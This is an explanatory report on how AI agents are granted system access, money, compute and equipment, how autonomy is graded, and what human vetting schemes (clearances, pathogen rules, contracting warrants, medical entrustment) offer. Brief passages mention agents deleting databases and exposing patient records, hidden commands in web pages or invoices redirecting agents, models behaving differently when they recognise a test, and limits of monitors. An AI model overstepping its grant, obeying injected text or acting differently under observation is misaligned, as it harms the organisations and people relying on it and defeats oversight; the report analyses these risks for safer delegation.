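# How AI agents are given resources and autonomy, and what evidence is required

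## What an AI agent can be given, and how autonomy is graded

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. A chatbot can answer a question about a spreadsheet, while an agent can also open the spreadsheet, change a figure and email the result to a colleague. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a similar definition and lists running code, calling other software and messaging other agents as typical actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It surveyed 30 widely used products and included only those that could make at least three tool calls on their own, change things on a computer and work from a general instruction.

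Somebody has to decide what an agent may access, what it may spend and which steps it may take without asking. A grant is permission to use a resource, or to act without asking, within stated limits. Its scope is the set of actions, systems, amounts and times it covers. For example, a company that lets an agent read its sales records until Friday has made a grant that covers one system, one kind of action and a few days.

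### Four kinds of resource

Most of what people give agents falls into four categories. System access is permission to read or change data, files, accounts and software. Money lets an agent make purchases, transfers and trades. Computing power is time on processors, which an agent can use to run simulations, train models or start other agents. Physical equipment includes laboratory instruments, robots, vehicles and drones. These categories overlap. For example, an agent with the password to a company's cloud account has system access, but each machine it starts there also uses computing power and costs money.

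Agents increasingly have tools that change things as well as tools that look things up. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects agents to outside software. Tools that act directly on the world, by editing files, sending email or steering drones, rose from 27% to 65% of use over that period. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not prove that an agent ever called the tool. Most of the action tools served medium-stakes work such as file editing, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

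Consider an invented case. A company makes protective coatings, and its chief chemist asks a research agent to find out why one of them cracks in the cold. The agent returns a plan with four requests:

- read access to the company's database of past tests;
- $2,000 for supplies;
- 500 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models and many simulations;
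- two days on a laboratory robot that mixes and tests samples.

On eight processors the simulations would take a little over two and a half days.

None of these requests specifies how freely the agent may act. The same $2,000 could be on a payment card that the agent uses as it sees fit, or in a budget from which a purchasing clerk pays for each order the agent proposes. The agent has more autonomy with the card, where autonomy means how much the agent does without a person deciding or approving.

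In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use two examples to distinguish an agent's power to affect things from its autonomy. An agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has little power and a great deal of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has more power and less autonomy. Stein makes the same distinction, saying that tools determine an agent's "action space" while its configuration determines its autonomy. The coding agent Claude Code has a setting that turns off approval prompts (requests that a person allow one action before the agent takes it) without adding any tools.

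### Who decides

Developers make the first choices, because they train the model and set the product's defaults. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works on its own once a task starts, according to Staufer and colleagues, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops for approval at sensitive points such as a checkout.

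The organisation that deploys an agent then connects it to real systems and can change many of those defaults. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, requires approval for actions by default, but agents triggered by a change in the data can run without approval. Users decide the rest as they work, by choosing a task, approving steps or interrupting the agent. Governments set outer limits through law, for instance on who may see medical records or drive on a public road. They have also begun to monitor agents' tools directly. Stein's tracking of transaction tools, for example, was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities.

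Because so many parties are involved, each can assume that another has set the limit. Staufer and colleagues point out that the maker of an agent-building platform cannot foresee every use, and the business using it cannot inspect the underlying model. Seven of the 13 enterprise products in their survey described options for adding guardrails but documented no containment of the agent itself.

The agent should not fill that gap, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) rules out letting an agent set its own bounds while it runs. *Delegation Rights* (2026) also limits users to passing on rights they hold themselves. If the chief chemist may not open the payroll files, she cannot give the research agent access to them.

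### What a complete grant states

A grant that others can check and enforce has five parts. The table fills them in for the research agent's database request.

| Part | What it fixes | The database request |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The task that the permission serves | Find out why the coating cracks in the cold |
| Scope | Systems, actions and amounts | Read test records for that coating; change nothing; open no customer files |
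| Duration | When the permission starts and lapses | Ten working days from approval |
| Supervisor | The person who watches and answers for the agent | The chief chemist |
| Conditions for ending it | Events that stop it early | The task is done, the chemist withdraws access, or the agent tries to read other files |

A grant can easily leave out a part. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes one in which a human owner, Alice, lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires automatically. This grant specifies the owner, action, amount and period, but it does not state a purpose, so it would allow a reckless trade of $49,000.

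Scope also has to separate advice from action. In *Accountable partial understanding*, recommending a firewall change and making it require different kinds of authority. Ending a grant requires more than recording the decision. Under the scheme in *Delegation Rights*, revocation would cancel the agent's live credentials (the keys, tokens or accounts that prove to a system who is acting), halt queued actions and, where rules require it, start deleting data.

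*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, would have each team keep a register of what it has delegated, why, at what level of autonomy and with what results so far. It argues that organisations under pressure to produce tend to keep increasing delegation, and that a written record makes it easier to reduce it without blame. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, warns of grants that nobody consciously makes, where an agent's authority grows out of default settings or a broad consent form. He also worries that a supervisor who hands over a task for long enough may lose the skill to judge whether the agent is doing it well. Both papers argue for how people ought to write grants, and they rely more on experience with human organisations than on trials with agents.

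### The five levels of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely, and to the later SAE levels for self-driving cars. For AI agents, ARC adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which grade an agent by the role left to its user. The example products Feng and colleagues give date from June 2025, and several have changed since.

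| Level and user's role | How the work divides | Control the product must offer | Examples, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: operator | The user plans; the agent helps when called | User-managed planning; a call or an approval before each action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2: collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit or take over at any point | Handover in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
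| 3: consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work; the user supplies expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| 4: approver | The agent turns to the user only when blocked or before a consequential action | Approval requests, with conditions that the user can set | Devin, Manus |
| 5: observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

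To show how the levels differ, Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose model, tools and computer stay fixed, and ask it at every level to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user opens a browser and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user rewrites it and keeps the data analysis for herself. When the agent meets a paywall, it tells her, and she decides to skip the article. At level 3, the agent still consults her on the plan and on which literature to read more deeply, but she can no longer take over the work directly and instead comments on it for the agent to revise.

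Levels 3 and 4 are the hardest to tell apart. A level 3 agent might ask the user what she wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks her to confirm it. The level 4 agent also lists the websites that need a login and asks for the passwords, but otherwise it works alone. A level 5 agent delivers a finished report with charts, and the user's only control while it works is the ability to switch it off.

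Since the model and tools never change in this illustration, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can run unattended on a simple job. Commercial products partly support this. Staufer and colleagues found that a single chat product could operate at level 1 in ordinary conversation and between levels 3 and 5 in its "deep research" mode. They placed browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms operated at levels 1 and 2 while people were designing an agent, and often at levels 3 to 5 once the agent was running. The survey is not an independent check of the scale, because Staufer and colleagues graded the products from public documents without testing them, and Feng is an author of both works.

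The separation is less clean at level 4, where an agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem. If the research agent has to ask before "major purchases" but doesn't count a $900 order as major, it acts at level 5 for that order, whatever its designers intended. Users can also shift the level, since an approver who clicks yes to everything becomes an observer. Anthropic treats autonomy as the joint result of the model's behaviour, the user's habits and the product's design. Designers can choose the level they intend, but they have to observe the agent to find out the level at which it actually operates.

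Other scales divide autonomy differently. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) grades it from A0, where an agent may only observe, to A4, where it may act within set bounds and pass some of its authority to other agents. The scheme of Feng and colleagues has no separate level for such delegation, though delegation matters for a research agent that could use its 500 GPU-hours to run helper agents.

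### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent together with an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier, which could be a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company, would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or send the agent back for changes. Each certificate would cover one set of specifications and one operating environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool for editing databases, the certificate would need renewal.

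They suggest testing agents with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the testers repeat the tasks with a person who only approves or rejects, then with one who gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least human involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level.

This procedure is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate. A weak agent designed to run alone would fail the unaided round and be rated level 4 or lower, although nothing would stop it from running alone once in use. Lowering the pass mark would also raise an agent's level without any change to the agent. A certificate that caps autonomy has to show how much supervision an agent will accept, but this test is a better measure of how much help the agent needs.

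Outside testing was also rare when Staufer and colleagues looked: they found it documented for three of their 30 agents.

### Why a level does not settle a grant

Two agents at level 4 might each handle 1,000 items a day and get two of them wrong. One sorts incoming email into folders, and the other deletes customer records that a company no longer has to keep.

The email agent puts two messages in the wrong folders. Within a day or so, someone notices that an expected message is missing, finds it and moves it back. The other agent erases two records that the company needs. Nobody looks for an old record until there is a dispute or an audit, perhaps months later, and by then the backups may be gone too. The two agents have the same autonomy level and error rate, but a sensible manager would still treat them differently because she would consider how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone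 could undo it and how soon someone would notice.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list the first two of these among the task traits that should shape delegation. They class drafting an email and flagging a database entry as reversible, and sending an external email and deleting a database as irreversible. By that test, the email agent moves from reversible to irreversible actions once it may send replies, even if its level stays the same. On the speed of noticing, *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) examines whether someone can see a consequential change made by agents running scientific simulations before it becomes part of the campaign. If nobody spots a wrong setting on the first day, every later run builds on it.

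Stein cites such mistakes by deployed agents, which deleted working databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Stein attributes the damage to the agents' having tools whose actions could not be undone. On this account, the underlying model determines how likely an agent is to make a mistake, and the agent's tools determine whether the mistake does harm.

It is often better to change the resource than the level of autonomy. If the deletion agent can only mark records, and the system erases them 30 days later, people have time to catch errors. If the agent were instead dropped to level 1 and a person had to approve 1,000 deletions a day, that person would probably stop reading the requests. Feng and colleagues have a similar concern about level 4. They recommend level 4 for large numbers of low-stakes decisions, level 1 for high-stakes expert work, and level 5 mainly for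 closed environments where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

The research agent's four requests also differ on these three points. A bad purchase can lose at most $2,000, and it will show up on a statement. Wasted GPU-hours cannot be recovered, but the loss is capped. Read access does not let the agent alter anything, but if it copies trade secrets into a message to an outside supplier, nobody can recall them, and the leak might go unnoticed for a long time. If a robot knocks over a flask, the error is obvious at once, but noticing it does little to limit the harm if the contents are toxic.

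### How much autonomy people give in practice

The fullest public evidence on actual use comes from Anthropic. Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the service through which other companies build on Claude, and had Claude label each one. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Some human involvement appeared in 73%, and 0.8% (roughly 8,000 calls) looked irreversible.

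Claude also scored the calls for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Moving containers of metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. Routine checks on whether a computer system was still running scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. The scores are rough, but they fit the argument that an agent's level of autonomy and its potential for harm are different quantities.

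The researchers studied changes over time in Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, and it therefore argues against rules that would require approval of every action.

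That reading is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Claude Code starts with manual approval switched on, so the use of automatic approval had little room to fall. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so some of the rise may be due to other users dropping out.

The study has wider limits, most of which Anthropic states. It covers one provider, and Claude produced the labels. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes labelled a call as involving a person when none was. The 73% figure for human involvement is therefore an upper bound. At least about a quarter of the calls ran with no visible human involvement, though a customer may have reviewed the results later. The researchers also could not tell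 real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest groups were probably security evaluations.

Anthropic claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people let them exercise. It bases this partly on a comparison between what Claude can do and how long it works in practice. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes, and the median was around 45 seconds. As Anthropic concedes, METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the Claude Code figures are the time the model spends working. A model that finished a five-hour human task in 40 minutes would produce both numbers without any overhang. A 50% success rate is also weak support for granting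 autonomy where failure would do harm.

Anthropic's internal data provide better support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude Code also improved over those months, so the figures cannot establish that the earlier version was given less autonomy than it could handle.

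Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), complicates the claim. It examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The paper counted a session as a verified success only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. The success rate was 15% when the user seemed a novice at the task and 28% to 33% when the user seemed to have intermediate skill or better. The comparison adjusts for the type and value of the work, but not for everything else that might set skilled users apart. Experts also gave Claude more latitude. Each of their instructions led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

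There is fair evidence that an agent can take on more of the execution when a knowledgeable person sets its direction, but little evidence that it could work without that person. Nearly half of the tool calls in the February study came from software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works. The chief chemist could reasonably rely on these findings when deciding how closely to supervise the agent's simulation code, but they would help her very little with decisions about the $2,000 or the robot.

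## How people are given access to sensitive work, and what carries over to AI

Organisations had to decide whom to trust with secrets, pathogens, public money and patients long before AI agents existed. Their procedures address the same questions that the chief chemist faces: what someone wants to do, what evidence supports it, who decides, how far the permission goes and when it is reviewed. The four procedures in the table concern people, but similar ones exist for projects and machines. For example, committees of scientists review requests for supercomputer time, and regulators admit driverless cars to public roads in stages.

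| Step | US security clearance | US Select Agent Program | US contracting warrant | Medical training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | An employer sponsors someone for a sensitive post | A laboratory registers and names the staff who will handle pathogens | An agency proposes an official to sign contracts | A trainee seeks to do a task with less help |
| Evidence | Questionnaire, records, interviews | Site inspection; an FBI check of each person | Experience, training, judgement, character | Supervisors' observations of the trainee at work |
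| Who decides | Government adjudicators | The federal agencies that run the programme | A senior official in the agency | Supervising doctors or a training committee |
| Permission | Eligibility for secrets, then particular files as the work requires | Access to listed pathogens at a registered site | Power to sign contracts within stated limits | One task at a stated level of supervision |
| Review | Continuous checks of records | Inspections, and renewal at least every three years | Agency oversight; the warrant can end with the job | Further observation, with supervision raised or lowered |

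### Security clearances

People cannot apply for a US security clearance on their own. According to RAND, an agency first makes a conditional job offer and, if the job requires a clearance, sponsors the person for one. A background investigation, an eligibility decision and enrolment in continuous vetting follow. Investigators may examine the person's finances, travel, foreign contacts and drug use, and interview neighbours and relatives, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*.

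Trained officials called adjudicators then weigh the findings under 13 guidelines. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) lists them: allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. For any incident, adjudicators consider nine factors, including how serious and recent it was, whether the person acted under pressure and how likely it is to happen again. They must consider favourable as well as unfavourable information, which the guidelines call the "whole-person concept". But they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so they can refuse access to an applicant with a thin or puzzling record without proof that he did something wrong.

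Adjudicators can also approve someone with a warning, or grant an exception if specific measures would keep the risk manageable. When a problem emerges with someone who already has access, they consider whether that person reported it and answered questions truthfully. According to the guidelines, this evidence has limits. For allegiance, there is "no positive test", only negative indicators.

Someone with a clearance can see a particular file only if they also have a "need to know", meaning that their official work requires the information. This is least privilege applied to people (the rule that someone gets only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it). The research agent's access would take the same two decisions. The company might approve the agent's model for confidential work in general, but the chemist would still have to justify giving the agent the test records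 for one coating.

Until recently, the government rechecked people with security clearances mainly through periodic reinvestigations. Continuous vetting replaces these with automated checks of records. *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*, a memo from the federal personnel office (OPM), says these checks find risks in near real time instead of once every five years. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) retired its reinvestigation products, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. In February, DCSA (2026) extended enrolment in Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests, to more contractor staff. Smith's *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (2026) explains that these staff must still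 update a questionnaire every five years.

The change is incomplete. By the third quarter of fiscal 2026, continuous vetting covered 78% of the vetted workforce, and the council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor". Monitoring also creates work. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a recruitment site for cleared staff, reports about 113 new actionable alerts per 10,000 people each quarter. The council names follow-up on such alerts as one reason DCSA's open investigations rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter.

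Slow vetting creates pressure to let people start before it is finished. The fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114, so agencies sometimes grant interim access. Homeland Security News Wire relays a report that one presidential aide worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process, although the president had authorised interim clearances for six months at most. Interim access is easier to limit for an AI agent, because the company can issue a credential that expires automatically on a set date.

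### Dangerous pathogens

The federal Select Agent Program regulates work with pathogens and toxins that could severely harm health or agriculture, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it jointly.

The programme approves places and people separately. A laboratory has to register, state which agents it will hold and for what work, and appoint an official who answers for compliance. Inspectors examine its safety and security arrangements. Each person who will have access must pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches its databases for specific legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use. This is much narrower than a clearance investigation, which assesses the whole person. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess whether its staff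 are suitable, before they start and while they have access.

Only approved people can therefore work with anthrax, and only in registered laboratories. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would similarly approve an agent only for a particular setting. For the two days on the robot, the company would need to approve the robot's enclosure, its emergency stop and the chemicals within its reach, as well as the agent. Good results with water-based coatings in one room would not justify moving the agent to a room full of flammable solvents.

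### Contracting warrants and bonds

Only certain officials can sign contracts for the US government. An agency appoints each contracting officer by a written certificate, usually called a warrant, which states any limits on the officer's authority, such as a maximum contract value. The appointing official considers experience, training and character, but much of the protection against a bad appointment comes from the limit. If the agency misjudges someone with a $250,000 warrant, that person still can't sign a valid contract for $5 million.

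The limit also affects outsiders, because the government is generally not bound by a promise that exceeds an officer's actual authority unless somebody with enough authority later ratifies it. Private companies have less protection, because courts may hold a company to a deal made by someone who reasonably appeared to have authority. National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace* asks whether an agent that writes from a company email address under a corporate signature could commit an employer to a leave arrangement, as a human representative could. An instruction telling the research agent to spend no more than $2,000 would give the company little protection if a supplier never saw it and accepted a $9,000 order.

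Governments also vet the companies they hire. A company that needs classified information for a contract must get its own clearance, which involves disclosing foreign owners and other foreign influence. In May 2026 the Department of Defense proposed extending this disclosure to many contractors that handle no classified material, on contracts over $5 million. These contractors would have three business days to report relevant changes in ownership or control, according to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026).

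On larger federal construction projects, the contractor must also supply a performance bond, in which a third party, the surety, promises to pay or to have the work completed if the contractor fails. The surety would lose money if it backed a weak firm, so it examines the firm's accounts and past work before it signs. The government benefits from this check as well as from the surety's promise.

Insurers could play this role for AI agents. The Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026), an account of a meeting of company lawyers, reports that insurers are asking pointed questions about AI controls and that some adjust prices and limits based on the answers. But much of the market neither expressly covers nor excludes losses caused by AI, so a company might learn only after an accident whether it was covered.

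### Medical trainees

Teaching hospitals have to let trainees treat patients before they are fully competent, because treating patients is the only way to become so. Many now organise decisions about what a trainee may do around entrustable professional activities (EPAs). Ten Cate's *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* defines an EPA as a unit of professional practice that supervisors can entrust to a sufficiently competent learner. Managing an uncomplicated birth, for example, requires knowledge, manual skill and communication at once, so ten Cate considers it better to assess the whole activity than each competence separately.

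The usual scale has five levels:

1. The trainee watches.
2. The trainee does the task with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee works alone, with a supervisor close enough to come quickly.
4. The trainee works without supervision.
5. The trainee supervises others.

A resident may be at level 4 for a normal birth and level 2 for a caesarean on the same day.

*Formal Versus Informal Judgments* describes the informal decisions faculty doctors must make every day about what a resident may do and how closely to supervise. Dutch training programmes in obstetrics and gynaecology have also made formal decisions for more than ten years. A supervisor who has never met a trainee can rely on an earlier formal decision. *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training* argues that asking whether to grant a trainee a stated level of autonomy fits health care better than most current forms of assessment.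 A senior doctor can't tell from an examination mark of 78% whether she can leave the trainee to work without her.

This system is the closest of the four to what an agent needs. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) likewise observes that one agent may have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. Level 5 also corresponds to agents that are allowed to pass work to other agents.

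Medical entrustment, however, relies on a rough order of difficulty. A doctor who can handle a complicated birth can almost certainly handle a simple one. A model can solve a hard problem and then fail at something a beginner would get right, so its success at one task is weaker evidence that it can do similar ones. The company would have to test separately whether the model can place an order and whether it can cancel one.

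### Screening for a rare fault

Employers and security agencies would like a test that identifies untrustworthy people before they do any damage. The polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, is the best-studied attempt. A committee of scientists reviewed it for the US government. Their report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), gives the results of the same test at two settings for an imagined population of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies.

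| Setting | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Loyal employees passed | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 | About 1 in 200 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 | About 1 in 20 |

The sensitive setting catches 80% of the spies and wrongly flags 16% of everyone else. Sixteen per cent of 9,990 loyal people is a large number, while 80% of ten spies is a small one. In general, if *p* is the share of people with the fault, *s* the share of them the test catches and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, the chance that a flagged person has the fault is

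*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.001, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.16, this comes to about 0.005, or half of one per cent.

A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses eight spies. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but clearing everyone would be correct for 99.9%, so overall accuracy is close to meaningless when what the test looks for is rare. For half of its flags to be correct while it still caught eight spies, the test could wrongly flag only eight loyal employees, a false-alarm rate 1/200 that of the sensitive setting.

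The polygraph is probably less accurate than the council assumed. The assumed accuracy was higher than the research supported, and nearly all of that research concerned specific incidents such as mock thefts, where the questions are clearer than in general screening. Trained spies might also learn to beat the test. The council concluded that federal agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees, and that a positive result should at most trigger further investigation. The clearance guidelines likewise forbid adverse action based solely on an examiner's reading of a polygraph.

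Doctors often handle imperfect screening by giving a better test to everyone who fails the first. The council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. A second test no better than the first would help only a little. If its errors were independent of the first test's, about 262 people would fail both, including about six spies. The total would be far higher if the same anxious but honest people failed both times.

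Passing isn't very informative either. One in 1,000 employees is a spy, compared with about one in 1,245 of those who pass at the strict setting. The council worried that agencies would relax their other precautions because of a result like that.

The same arithmetic applies to software that monitors AI agents. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of which leak confidential data, and the monitoring software has the error rates of the sensitive setting. It would raise 1,606 alerts a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 134 hours, a full day's work for about 17 people.

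The company does have an advantage over the polygraph examiner, because it can confirm or rule out many suspected faults. For example, it can check a log to see whether a file went to an outside address. Broad monitoring therefore makes sense for acts that someone can verify afterwards. A test for a hidden disposition, such as a willingness to deceive when the stakes are high, has much the same problem as the polygraph. There may be no independent record to check the result against, and nobody knows what share of models has the disposition. Without that share, no one can convert a test result into a probability that a particular model is safe.

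### Where an agent differs from a person

AI's biggest advantage in this comparison is that it can be tested repeatedly. An investigator cannot find out how an applicant would have behaved with larger debts or worse friends, but engineers can give a model the same purchasing task 3,000 times, varying the price, the supplier or a forged instruction on the invoice. A fault that occurs in one run in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 independent runs. Engineers can also return the model to the same starting state each time, whereas a person would remember earlier attempts. The results still depend on whether the testers thought of the right situations, and on evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

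A company can also record an agent's work in far more detail than an employee's. It can keep every command, message and payment. If it has also saved the model version, the settings and the state of the surrounding systems, it can replay a failure from the point where the agent went wrong. But these records don't fully explain why the agent acted as it did. Kolt (2026), a legal scholar, argues that monitoring may not be effective where agents make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale.

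The comparison is weakest when many copies of one model work at once. Ten contracting officers have different training and temperaments, so a misleading invoice that fools one will probably not fool them all. It may fool every copy of a model, because copies share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. This undermines the common safeguard of adding a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 5% of bad orders and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of bad orders will get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, the pair could miss nearly the full 5%. Giving copies different instructions and information will make them diverge somewhat, but the company should not rely on that.

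Shared weights also change how screening can fail. An organisation that clears 10,000 employees judges each one separately and will be wrong about a few. If it instead approves one model and runs 10,000 copies, a mistake in that single judgement applies to every copy.

A track record is also weaker evidence for an AI agent than for a person. Adjudicators can use an applicant's past conduct because the applicant is the same person who ran up the debts and paid them off. A new version of a model may behave differently from the old one under the same product name. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* reports that companies building agents on other firms' models argue that they can't say when a model will be retuned, restricted or retired. The research agent might have placed 500 faultless orders using a model that is no longer running.

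People also change, which is why governments adopted continuous vetting. But people tend to change gradually and often leave traces such as unpaid bills or an arrest. An unchanged model has no equivalent of new debts or a drinking problem, while an update can alter its behaviour overnight. Whoever grants access can address this by naming the model version in the grant and repeating the tests before extending it to a new version. Repeating automated tests costs much less than investigating another person.

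Deterrence hardly carries over to AI agents. A contracting officer who takes a bribe risks prison, and a contractor who defaults may have to repay the surety. The National Research Council thought that even the polygraph may deter some wrongdoing, because people believe it works. Kolt argues that incentives and enforcement may fail with AI agents, and Mondaq's *When AI Agents Misbehave* points out that nobody can sue or sanction the agent itself. Training does reward and penalise a model's behaviour, but this shapes the model before it is put to work and doesn't give the working agent a career to protect.

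The law can still put pressure on the people around the agent. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. This gives a company a reason to restrict its agents, but holding an individual employee responsible may be less fair. *AI Agents In the Workplace* places responsibility on whoever deployed the agent for the task, though that person may have had no say over the model or its permissions.

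Adjudicators also ask who else might influence an applicant, and the Department of Defense asks who owns a contractor. Several parties can influence an agent. Its developer shaped its behaviour in training, the company that sells the product may add instructions, and a stranger can hide commands in a web page the agent reads. Recruiting a human insider can take months of bribery or pressure, but a single paragraph on a supplier's website might be enough to redirect an agent.

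According to the clearance guidelines, "no amount of oversight or security procedures" can replace a trusted person's integrity. But nobody can yet establish an AI model's integrity with much confidence, so for AI agents, the parts of the human systems that limit damage, such as spending ceilings and registered sites, should be given more weight than the parts that judge character.

### Treating agents like employees

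Several lawyers and consultants want companies to adapt their existing staff controls for AI agents. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, of the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, argue that a company keeps its legal obligations when it delegates work to AI. They distinguish access from authority. An accounts clerk may be able to open the payment system without being allowed to approve payments, and they think the same should hold for an agent. Because an agent may not follow a written policy, they would back up its instructions with technical permissions, approval gates and logs.

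They also recommend periodic tests for agents with significant authority, under both realistic and hostile conditions. The testers would check whether an agent respects its restrictions, protects sensitive information, waits for human approval and resists attempts to widen its powers. If it oversteps, the company could narrow its permissions or reconfigure, retrain, suspend or retire it. They accept that no set of controls can eliminate misconduct.

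The company lawyers at The Legal 500's meeting similarly advised firms to delegate to agents as rigorously as they delegate the authority to sign. Each agent would have a named human owner, a list of permitted systems and a point at which it must stop and ask. Most of the lawyers also recognised that it is hard to find out which agents a company is already running. Bain's *Agentic AI Governance Risk and Controls for Business Leaders* takes the comparison further and advises treating each agent "like an employee", with its own identity, credentials and job description.

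The best evidence against this language comes from *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 1,200 managers. It found that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. The share of accountability assigned to individuals fell by 9 percentage points, and the share assigned to the AI rose by 8. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) raises the same two concerns about the marketing of agents as digital staff. If managers review an order less carefully because an AI agent called "Alex from purchasing" has already checked it, the company loses some of the human review that its other controls depend on.

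This finding is a stronger argument against giving agents job titles than against the controls. A company can give an agent a separate account, a spending limit and a responsible owner without giving it a human name or a place on the organisation chart. Bain's advice combines the controls with the job title, and firms would do better to separate them.

Kolt's objection is broader because it concerns how the controls work. Suspending an employee stops the immediate harm, may change how she behaves later and warns her colleagues. Suspending an agent only stops the immediate harm. Retraining the agent may change how it behaves later, but someone has to test whether that repair worked.

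Some insider-risk practice also depends on human motives. *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency's new edition adds material on access control, visitor screening and hostile staff departures. Access control limits an AI agent as well as it limits a person, whatever causes the misbehaviour, but advice on dismissing a resentful employee has no obvious counterpart for AI agents. According to Edwards, the guide discusses AI as a means of manipulating or deceiving people inside an organisation.

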